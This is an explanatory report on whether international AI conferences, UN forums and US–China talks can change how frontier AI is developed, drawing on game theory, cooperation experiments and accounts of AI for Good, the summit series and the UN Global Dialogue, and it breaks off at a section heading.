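# Can international conferences and regular dialogue steer AI development?

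## The forums, and what it would mean for them to steer AI

Governments, companies and UN bodies have met regularly to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held its first AI for Good conference in Geneva. Britain started a series of government summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. The United States and China have held their own talks since 2024, and in July 2026 the UN convened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. None of these forums can order a company to test a model or withhold one. They steer AI only if they lead participants to do something they would not have done otherwise.

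### Frontier models and who builds them

Much of this diplomacy concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model can leave the frontier within months as the technology advances. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo on how to organise the government summits, uses the related term "advanced AI", which also covers specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful AI systems of the day.

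Few organisations can build such models, because training one takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money. The best-known developers are American, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. US companies narrowly lead Chinese ones and dominate advanced chips, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, which cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek make up for weaker chips partly by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in model quality. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports a UN scientific panel's estimate that the US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

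A text on frontier models that 190 governments sign may change very little if the US and China, which have most of the developers, stay out. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) argues that hopes for any global approach to safety depend on the two working together. Other countries often host the big meetings. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, points out that Britain got both the US and China to sign a declaration in 2023, but lacks Washington's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight.

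### Kinds of forum

The UN runs the widest forums. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, created the Global Dialogue by consensus. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with an Assembly mandate. It meets again in New York in May 2027. AI for Good is also a UN event, but it is closer to a trade fair with a policy programme attached. ITU's press release *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) advertised robotics demonstrations, start-up competitions and a film festival alongside discussions of technical standards.

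Government summits are more selective, and the host largely decides the guests and agenda. The AI Summit Series has been held at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, dates a Swiss minister announced at the Global Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues argued that no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems and that the series should keep that focus.

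Other forums are clubs with closed membership. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a larger group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 adds China, India and other big economies. Hosts sometimes invite outsiders, as France did at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, when it brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. The United States and China have also begun to form their own groups. Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese project whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026. The Washington Examiner commentary *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) notes that the United States did not sign.

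Bilateral talks let two governments discuss AI in private. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026 during their trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used the occasion to propose a system of alerts about AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and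 to continue the dialogue, with the next round due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 means informal talks among academics, former officials and civil society leaders, who can explore what their governments are unable or unwilling to discuss in public; the definition comes from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). American and Chinese experts have met in this way for years, sometimes working through simulated crises. One of them, R. David Edelman, had taken part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years when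 he described it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). (Velasco and colleagues use the same two labels for something else, an inner and an outer tier of summit guests.)

### The main meetings, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Meeting and host | Who attended | Type of document or result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2017; seventh summit 7–10 July 2026 | AI for Good, Geneva; ITU, with Switzerland | Officials, companies, researchers, UN agencies; over 11,000 people from 169 countries in 2025 | Work on standards; in 2026 a commission of about 44 leaders | ITU; Tanner and colleagues |
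| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Government working groups, Britain's among them | Soft law | Ritchie and colleagues |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park; Britain | 27 countries, including the US and China | Declaration | ITU; Ritchie and colleagues |
| 2024 | Track 2 dialogue, Thailand | American and Chinese experts | Unofficial talks | ITU |
| May 2024 | US–China talks, Geneva | Government delegations | Talks | Brookings |
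| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit; South Korea | Governments and companies | Declaration; pledges by 16 companies | ITU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris; France | Governments, companies, civil society | Declaration | ITU |
| February 2026 | AI summit, New Delhi; India | Governments, companies, civil society | Declaration | ITU |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian; France | G7 leaders, five partner countries, AI executives | Nine declarations, one on protecting minors online | Tanner and colleagues |
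| 25–26 June 2026 | Pax Silica summit, Washington; US State Department | Partner and affiliate countries, companies | Joint statement by the US and 34 others | Tanner and colleagues |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Global Dialogue, Geneva; UN | Over 4,200 people from UN member states, companies, civil society | Scientific panel's report, presented there | EJIL: Talk!; Tanner and colleagues |
| 17–20 July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai; China | More than 1,400 guests, by the advance announcement | Action plan; agreement founding an organisation | Tanner and colleagues |
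| 2 September 2026 | G20 innovation ministers; United States | Ministers, including China's and the EU's | Consensus statement | Washington Examiner |
| 20 September 2026 | US–China trade consultations, New York | Government delegations | Talks; US proposal on incident alerts | Stanciuc |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | The two presidents | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | CBS News; Xinhua |
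| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | The two presidents | Agreement to draw up an action plan on relations in general | Xinhua |

The attendance figures are less reliable than they look. Tanner and colleagues report that all 193 UN member states attended the Global Dialogue, while the scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! count nearly 170. ITU's figure of 11,000 attendees for 2025 includes everyone who attended a separate set of UN events on the information society.

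### What the documents can and cannot require

A declaration is a text that governments endorse at a meeting and that creates no legal duty. A pledge is a voluntary public promise by a company or government to take a stated action, which usually makes it easier to check. At Seoul, for example, companies promised to publish documents by a set date. Both are forms of what lawyers call soft law, written norms that are meant to guide conduct but are not binding. The OECD principles of 2019, which call for AI to be fair, transparent, safe and accountable, are a typical example. Soft law can still influence governments. Ritchie and colleagues found that British government reports drew on those principles for years, as late as a 2023 guide for officials on automated decisions.

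A treaty binds the states that join it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to end the production and import of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and each state then imposed rules on chemical companies at home. The EU's AI Act, like domestic law, applies to companies directly, but lawmakers can still loosen it. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues record. Some legal acts don't require companies to do anything. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain new models before release, but expressly leaves participation voluntary.

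The legal difference between these instruments is whether anyone can penalize those who break them. That doesn't determine whether they change anything, because companies sometimes follow a text that nobody enforces, and governments sometimes ignore a treaty.

### The test: what would have happened anyway?

Steering AI means causing developers or governments to do something about AI that they would not otherwise have done. For a meeting to do this, it must first produce a text or a body, such as a scientific panel. Someone must then act on it, for example a company that rewrites its release policy, a ministry that finds money, or a parliament that passes a law. That action must then change how developers build, test or release AI.

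Attendance and signatures come at the start of the chain, and we can learn little about the later steps from them. Suppose, for example, that at a conference with twelve thousand delegates, ninety governments sign a declaration that developers should test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons. Only three companies build models for which the test matters. Alder has already run such tests for two years and continues to do so. Birch had no plans to test, but sets up a full programme because a minister who signed the declaration keeps asking about it. Cedar would have run no tests without the declaration, and now runs half of them.

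Compliance means acting in line with a text, whether or not the text is the reason. Two of the three companies, Alder and Birch, comply. Effect means the difference the text made, and it made a difference at Birch and Cedar. An observer who checked only compliance would credit the summit for Alder, where it changed nothing, and mark it down for Cedar, where it did some good. The ninety signatures and twelve thousand badges would have been the same if all three companies had ignored the declaration. If Birch's tests reveal a danger and Birch releases the model anyway, the summit has changed a testing budget but not the product.

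Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the Bletchley Park summit, so in practice the test relies on indirect evidence. Dates are the easiest evidence to get. If a company adopted a policy long before a summit, the summit did not cause it, but a company that adopted one the week before may have wanted something to announce. Other useful evidence includes how companies that were not asked to sign behaved, what the decision-makers have said about their reasons, and whether a new law, a large customer or an embarrassing accident was also pushing the company towards the same decision at the time.

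Claims made for the forums often cover only the texts and bodies they produced, which are early steps toward steering AI. In their memo, Velasco and colleagues credit the first two summits with an international declaration on advanced AI safety, the company pledges, a scientific report and the founding of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. They also make the bolder claim that the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies. That would count as steering, but establishing it would require knowing what those teams could do afterwards that they could not do before.

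A meeting can steer AI by speeding it up, as well as by slowing it down or making it safer. The joint statement from the Pax Silica summit in June 2026 commits its signatories to a pro-growth approach, and the G20 ministers agreed on pro-innovation policy in September. On 1 July, days after the Pax Silica summit, the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million, aimed at a system that would speed shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals through customs, starting in Panama. If chips reach data centres sooner because of the summit, it will have steered AI. But the money came from an existing American fund for semiconductor supply chains, and the US government might have spent it on something similar without the summit.

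## When talking changes what rivals do

A developer that promises to test its models for longer gives up time, and nobody can make its rivals do the same. A rival's promise might still persuade it to wait, depending largely on how much it would gain by racing ahead while the others held back. Game theorists study such choices with payoff tables, which list what each party gets from every combination of decisions. A small change to one number in the table can determine whether talk without enforcement changes what the parties do.

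### A race that trust could stop

Suppose two developers, Elm and Fir, are each about to release a more powerful model. Each can restrain itself by spending several months on safety tests first, or race. They decide at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting both profit and danger, with Elm's payoff first.

| | Fir restrains | Fir races |
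|---|---|---|
| **Elm restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Elm races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Elm does best by matching what Fir does. If Fir restrains, Elm gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If Fir races, Elm gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Elm's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks Fir is to restrain. If Elm puts that probability at p, restraint gives it 4p on average, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

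If Elm's managers see a 50% chance that Fir will hold back, restraint is worth 2 to them and racing 2.5, so they race. If meeting Fir's managers at a summit raises their estimate to 80%, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. The meeting changes Elm's choice without any threat of a penalty or any change in the payoff for each outcome. It must also persuade Fir, because Elm gets nothing if it holds back while Fir races.

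Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. The trust they need depends on the payoffs. In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) use a version in which a shared stag is worth 9 to each hunter, rabbits are worth 8 to a hunter who chases them alone and 7 to each if both do, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. By the same calculation, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if each hunter is at least 7/8 sure that the other will hunt it too.

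### Would a racer make the same promise?

Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Such messages can still change what the listener believes, and so what the listener does. To judge whether a promise is credible, Farrell and Rabin ask whether the speaker would want to keep it if the listener believed it. They call a promise that passes this test self-committing. Elm's promise passes because, if Elm expects Fir to show restraint, keeping the promise gives Elm 4 rather than 3.

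They also ask whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the promise only if it were true. Elm's promise fails this test because, even if Elm plans to race, it gets 3 when Fir trusts it and restrains, but only 2 when Fir races too. Elm would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise gives the listener no information, so talk cannot lead two wary players to the better outcome.

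Farrell and Rabin find the argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They compare it with price-fixing. A company that asks a competitor to join it in cutting output wants the competitor to agree even if the company itself plans to cheat, so by Aumann's logic the request should achieve nothing. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and experiments generally support the lawmakers' view that such talk matters. Lying in Aumann's example also makes sense only if Elm doubts that its promise will work, because if Elm did convince Fir, it would do better to keep its word.

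Laboratory results mostly support Farrell and Rabin. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's survey of such experiments, reports that pairs in two-player stag hunts reached the better outcome much more often when one randomly chosen player could announce a move beforehand. Letting both players announce their moves also helped, though less consistently. Talk helped much less when only one player stood to gain from the better outcome, which suggests it would also do less for an AI agreement that mainly benefits whoever is behind in the race.

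### When winning alone pays more

Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 and leave everything else as it was.

| | Fir restrains | Fir races |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Elm races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Fir restrains, Elm gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If Fir races, Elm gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for Elm whatever Fir does, and Fir faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if Elm were certain that Fir would keep a promise of restraint, Elm would still do better by racing, so promises alone fail, at least between players who care only about the payoffs in the table.

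The change from one game to the other is gradual. If a lone racer gets T, restraint is at least as good as racing for Elm when p, the probability that Fir holds back, is at least 2/(6 − T). That threshold is two-thirds at T = 3 and 80% at T = 3.5. At T = 4 Elm would have to be certain that Fir will hold back, and above 4 even certainty is not enough.

A meeting can therefore matter even if it builds no trust, by changing what developers believe about T. Evidence that a hasty release could ruin the company responsible would lower T. A briefing on the military uses of AI might raise it, and a government previously willing to wait might then decide to race. Expecting to deal with the same rival again can also make cheating less attractive, depending partly on how soon the next round comes.

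### Which game AI developers are in

The argument for treating AI development as a stag hunt is that developers share the dangers they create. If a company lost control of a powerful system, its own staff and customers would suffer with everyone else. A smaller disaster could bring strict regulation on the company that caused it and the rest of the industry. On this view, developers would rather reach the same point safely a little later than win the race, and they race mainly because they expect others to.

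People who see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma can point to the advantages of being ahead. The first company with a better model attracts customers and investors, while much of the harm from a careless release falls on other people. Governments may also expect a military advantage. American companies could lose their narrow lead over Chinese ones if they paused for a few months. And if better models speed up the development of their successors, a company that falls behind may never catch up.

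Whether talking changes what rivals do probably depends on what a developer must give up. A general slowdown looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that ignored it could take its rivals' customers. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons requires developers to give up far less, and an attack made with one company's model would hurt them all. Such testing is closer to a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do, and is a more promising subject for a pledge.

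Rivals may also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose Elm believes that racing alone is worth 3 and Fir believes it is worth 5. Fir will race whatever Elm says. If Elm suspects this, it will race too, although it would have kept its promise to a partner it trusted. Adding developers makes restraint harder to sustain if a single racer is enough to spoil it for the rest. If five rivals each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%, below the two-thirds that Elm needs.

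Some of what diplomats discuss requires hardly any trust. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two colleagues who want to eat together only have to agree on a restaurant, and neither gains by going elsewhere. Many technical standards work the same way. If every other developer reports AI incidents in one format, a developer gains little by using a different one.

Coordinating is harder when each side wants its own format. Agranov describes a 1989 experiment in which two players wanted to make matching choices but disagreed about which match was better. They matched 48% of the time without talking, 55% when both could announce a choice, and 95% when only one could. If diplomats behave similarly, a meeting that starts from one host's draft may make more progress than one where every delegation presents its own.

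Governments also use meetings to exchange facts, which raises a different credibility problem. If a government's AI system breaks into a foreign network by accident, the government will want the other side to know it was unintended. But a government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. An incident channel like the one Trump and Xi agreed to set up is therefore more useful if messages come with evidence, such as the AI system's records.

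When the motive to mislead is weaker, a vague statement can be more believable than an exact one. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants to seem slightly more able than she is. Her employer can't trust a precise score, because she would inflate it a little. The employer may still be able to trust a broad category, since claiming a higher one could land her in a job she can't handle. Similarly, a developer might be honest about whether a model's risk is low or high, but not about exactly how high it is.

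### What people do in experiments

In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, people who can talk cooperate far more than the payoffs alone would suggest. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries without a government to force them. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk once or repeatedly, groups that could punish one another, and groups that could talk once and then punish.

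Ostrom (2005) describes an experiment in which eight people each received either 10 or 25 tokens in every round. A token kept out of a common pool earned a fixed 5 cents. A token in the pool could earn more, but the return on every token there fell as the group put more in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, but players who cared only about their own earnings would put in 64. Like developers in a race, each player gained by going further, and the group did worse as a result.

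In the groups that could talk, players first played ten rounds in silence. Before each further round, they talked face to face, then returned to their terminals to decide in private. Afterwards they saw the group's total but not how much each player had put in. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the results as a share of the most the group could gain from the pool.

With 10 tokens each, silent groups got 37% of the maximum, close to the 40% or so that self-interested play would give them. Groups that talked before every round got nearly 100%, and players broke the agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions. With 25 tokens a single player could do much more damage, and the results varied more:

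| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of maximum gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | n/a |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39%, all lost once they had paid for the fines | n/a |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after the cost of the fines | n/a |
| Meet and adopt their own fines (four groups) | 93% | 4% |
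| Meet but adopt no fines (two groups) | 56% | 42% |

The groups that did not talk overused the pool so much that they would have done slightly better to leave it alone. Repeated talk raised the result from −3% to 62% without any fines. Players who suspected cheating could only scold the whole group, since they did not know who was responsible. A complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat comply again.

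The two groups that met but adopted no fines come closest to a summit that produces only a declaration. They did much better than the silent groups, although their members broke the agreement 42% of the time. But two groups is a very small sample, and both had chosen not to adopt fines, so they may have been less cooperative from the start. Fines were no substitute for talking. Some fined players took revenge on people they suspected of fining them, including some who had cooperated. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment with a similar resource, in which non-binding agreements increased cooperation but punishment did not.

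Other researchers have repeatedly found that talk increases cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results from experiments in which individual and group interests conflict. On average, talk raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Talk helped more in larger groups, which is encouraging for forums with many members. It made no significant difference whether people talked only before a series of rounds or during it as well.

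The kind of talk matters, though. Agranov reports that in prisoner's dilemma experiments, players who could only announce their intended move cooperated little or no more than those who couldn't communicate. Free conversation increased cooperation, especially face to face. Signing a declaration is more like announcing a move than talking freely, so the private conversations at a summit may change behaviour more than the text it produces.

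Psychologists and economists have several explanations for why talking helps rivals cooperate even when each would gain by racing. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (2016) tests three: people feel closer after talking, they learn to recognise cooperative partners, and they dislike breaking promises. Promises were important, but they did not account for most of the effect.

A dislike of breaking promises can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose a player loses 2 points to guilt for breaking a promise that the other player kept. The payoff for racing alone then falls from 5 to 3, and the game becomes the stag hunt in the first table.

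### From students to states and companies

Students playing for a few dollars may not be typical of other people, but Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, also describes experiments outside universities. More than 200 forest users in rural Colombia played a version of the common-pool game, with broadly the same results as the students. In another Colombian study, people from five villages could talk, while people from five others faced an outside limit on harvesting with a one in sixteen chance of inspection. Those under the outside rule took more from the forest than those who could talk. Among Brazilian fishers, behaviour in a cooperation game matched behaviour at work, since those who contributed more in the game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

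Larger stakes do not seem to change the broad pattern either. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) cites an experiment in Indonesia in which people divided sums worth three months' wages. More than half of the proposers still offered the other person between 40% and 50%. However, the experiment measured fairness rather than promise-keeping, and three months' wages is far less than a lead in AI would be worth.

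It is much less clear that the results apply to organisations. In the laboratory, the player who made a promise also decided whether to keep it. A minister who signs a declaration may be out of office when the time comes to act on it, and a chief executive who promises caution has to answer to investors. A company doesn't feel guilt about breaking a promise, though it may still suffer if employees leave or customers lose confidence. Experiments with students can't show how large that harm would be.

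Most of the experiments also gave every player the same resources and rewards, whereas AI developers and their governments differ in both. Discussion can still help when resources are unequal. Ostrom describes a common-pool experiment in which half the players had 24 tokens and the others had 8, and by Agranov's account discussion brought seven of the eight groups close to the best result. Agranov also cites a study in which talk increased contributions when players differed in either their resources or their potential gains, but not when they differed in both.

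Finally, Ostrom's players knew the payoffs and saw the group's total after every round, so they could tell when someone had cheated. Elm and Fir would have to guess at both. A company can train a model for months before its rivals know the model exists, and they may never learn which tests the company skipped.

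## AI for Good and the UN Global Dialogue

Most governments at the UN's AI meetings have no frontier developer at home, so they have no race of their own to slow down. They come as customers and regulators of technology that other countries build, and some come because few of their citizens can use it yet. AI for Good has mostly given them training and technical standards, and the Global Dialogue has given them a place to state their views. Either forum could still steer frontier developers, for instance if enough customers demanded the same safeguards, but someone outside the meeting would have to act first.

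### AI for Good since 2017

In her keynote *Together for AI for Good*, ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2026) traced the conference to a conviction that AI could help solve problems such as hunger, disease and climate change. The conference has grown fast, although the organisers' attendance figures are hard to compare. According to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), an ITU official at the 2025 conference announced over 9,000 participants, against 1,500 the year before, but these two numbers may not count the same thing. In *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), who chaired that day's discussions, wrote of more than 10,000.

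ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. That is about a tenth more than ITU's total of 11,000 for 2025, the nearest comparable figure. Both totals cover the whole week, including the WSIS Forum, a long-running UN meeting on digital development.

Much of the programme resembles the work of a development agency. Bogdan-Martin described a coalition of 70 partners that offers more than 200 courses in 13 languages, and a scheme with Google and the musician will.i.am to train thousands of students and teachers, starting in five countries. Israel Adegoke, a Nigerian engineer who built a Kiswahili speech recogniser that runs offline on simple devices, won an ITU contest with a model for health questionnaires. To explain why such work matters, Bogdan-Martin imagined a pregnant woman asking a chatbot about swollen legs.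 In English, the chatbot would probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year, but in Kiswahili it might tell her not to worry.

Projects like these can help people by widening access to AI, but they leave frontier companies free to build what they had already planned. An exception would be a public test that showed a well-known chatbot failing in Kiswahili, which might embarrass its developer into fixing it.

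AI for Good has also hosted talks on governance. The main result of its second annual AI Governance Dialogue, in July 2025, was a chairs' summary called "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", which ITU offered as input to the UN's Global Dialogue a year later.

In 2026 the conference added a body with more influential members, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Its members include heads of state, UN officials and executives such as Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Tanner and colleagues report that the commission first met on 8 July and made its priority the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The commission could let a president question a frontier developer in person. But no AI company has reason to resist connecting people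 to the internet, and in its closing statement ITU mentioned calls for urgent action on trust and access but no promise by the companies about their models.

### How an ITU standard comes about, and who uses it

ITU's standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Work on a new subject often starts in a focus group, a temporary committee that outsiders can join. A focus group cannot adopt standards, so it passes its drafts to a study group, a permanent technical committee that revises them and submits them to ITU's members for approval.

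An early AI example began in November 2017, five months after the first AI for Good conference, when Study Group 13, which deals with future networks, set up a focus group on machine learning in networks such as 5G. The group's draft set out which parts a machine-learning system in a mobile network needs, where they should go and how an operator should manage them. Study Group 13 took over the draft, and ITU adopted it in June 2019 as Recommendation Y.3172.

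ITU did not control whether anyone used Y.3172. A mobile operator could ask its suppliers to follow the standard, or a regulator could cite it in a rule, but neither has to, and there is little public record of private purchasing decisions. The standard's adoption is therefore better evidence that engineers agreed than that companies changed what they sell. Because the standard concerns mobile networks, a company that builds frontier models could ignore it.

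Some ITU standards have spread much further. Bogdan-Martin's examples were telephone numbers and digital certificates. Web browsers check that a website is genuine by reading its certificate, which uses a format that ITU defined. Every frontier developer with a website therefore relies on an ITU standard, and none has to be forced to, because a certificate that browsers can't read is useless.

ITU hopes to repeat this with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods or managing accounts with little supervision. In July 2026 it announced a focus group on agentic AI to develop ways for agents to prove their identity and for others to hold them accountable. A bank that receives a payment order from an agent, for example, needs to know whose agent it is. More than half of all internet traffic is already automated, according to ITU's standards director, Seizo Onoe, in *AI for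 Good 2026*.

This is probably AI for Good's best chance of reaching frontier developers, because they would gain from a shared format too, since an agent is worth less to its maker if banks turn it away. But if the new group took as long as the one on 5G, its first standard would arrive in early 2028, and by then the companies may have settled on their own format. An identity standard also would not change the model itself, so a bank could know exactly who runs an agent and still not know whether it is safe.

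Standards for testing models would be more directly relevant to safety. ITU's Study Group 21 works on ways to benchmark AI, and it was the basis for a workshop at the 2026 conference. But ITU competes with other standards bodies. Its own database of AI standards covers seven organisations, as Onoe explains, so a developer that wants to follow a standard has many options.

The law can push companies to adopt a standard. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which some policy experts counted Europe's approval of a first standard from the committee supporting the EU's AI Act among the summer's successes. A company that sells AI in Europe has a legal reason to care about such a standard. An ITU test method would need a similar push from a government or a large customer.

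### The Global Dialogue's mandate and first session

The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue with resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, fulfilling a promise in the Global Digital Compact, UN members' 2024 agreement on digital policy. The mandate covers safety, human rights, gaps between rich and poor countries, open-source AI and ways to make national rules compatible. It allows up to two days of meetings a year, alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Military uses of AI are outside the mandate, and UN officials present the Dialogue as a complement to other forums rather than a replacement, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

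The Global Dialogue is not guaranteed to continue after 2027. The resolution names only two sessions, Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and the General Assembly would have to arrange any that follow. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that a new secretary-general could not abolish the Dialogue without the Assembly, which created it, but could give it a lower priority.

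The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, spent six months consulting before the first session and received over 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the most. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, which means developing the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

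Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Some earlier estimates were higher. Over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States took part only at working level. UN secretary-general António Guterres set out four priorities, namely safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030.

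The governments' prepared statements show little agreement beyond access to AI. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. According to the analysis in EJIL: Talk!, one recurring theme could lead to real commitments, namely universal access to AI together with the ability to set conditions on it.

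### What the co-chairs' summary commits anyone to

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It is their account of the discussion, and it binds nobody. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
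- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

A government could comply with all four points without changing anything, because none of them specifies an amount of money, a date or a test that a developer must run. Child protection comes closest to being concrete and may be the easiest for governments to agree on, but someone still has to decide what a chatbot may not do with a twelve-year-old.

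Civil society groups had asked for much more. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions wanted the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on the most dangerous uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance, social scoring that harms people, and systems that meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They also wanted a precautionary approach to be the baseline for all AI development, and they wanted companies and governments to assess the effects on human rights before harm occurs. The four areas of agreement contain no ban and no duty to assess a system before its release.

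Aneja and Gupta doubt that more discussion of the same kind would help. They argue that researchers and campaigners had documented most of the harms long before the Dialogue, and that the UN has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They also complain that participants seldom identified who was responsible for the harms. Their suggestions include mandatory disclosure by frontier companies and practical tools for weaker regulators, such as standard conditions for buying AI. The second idea seems more achievable, since a ministry can change its own contracts without a treaty.

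The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The new co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says they are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities for international governance. This is harder than summarising a debate, which the co-chairs can do in their own words, because governments must accept the wording of a common understanding. Much will depend on whether the co-chairs use the months before May to prepare a short text on a few subjects or let every delegation add its own subjects.

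### The Bridgetown summit

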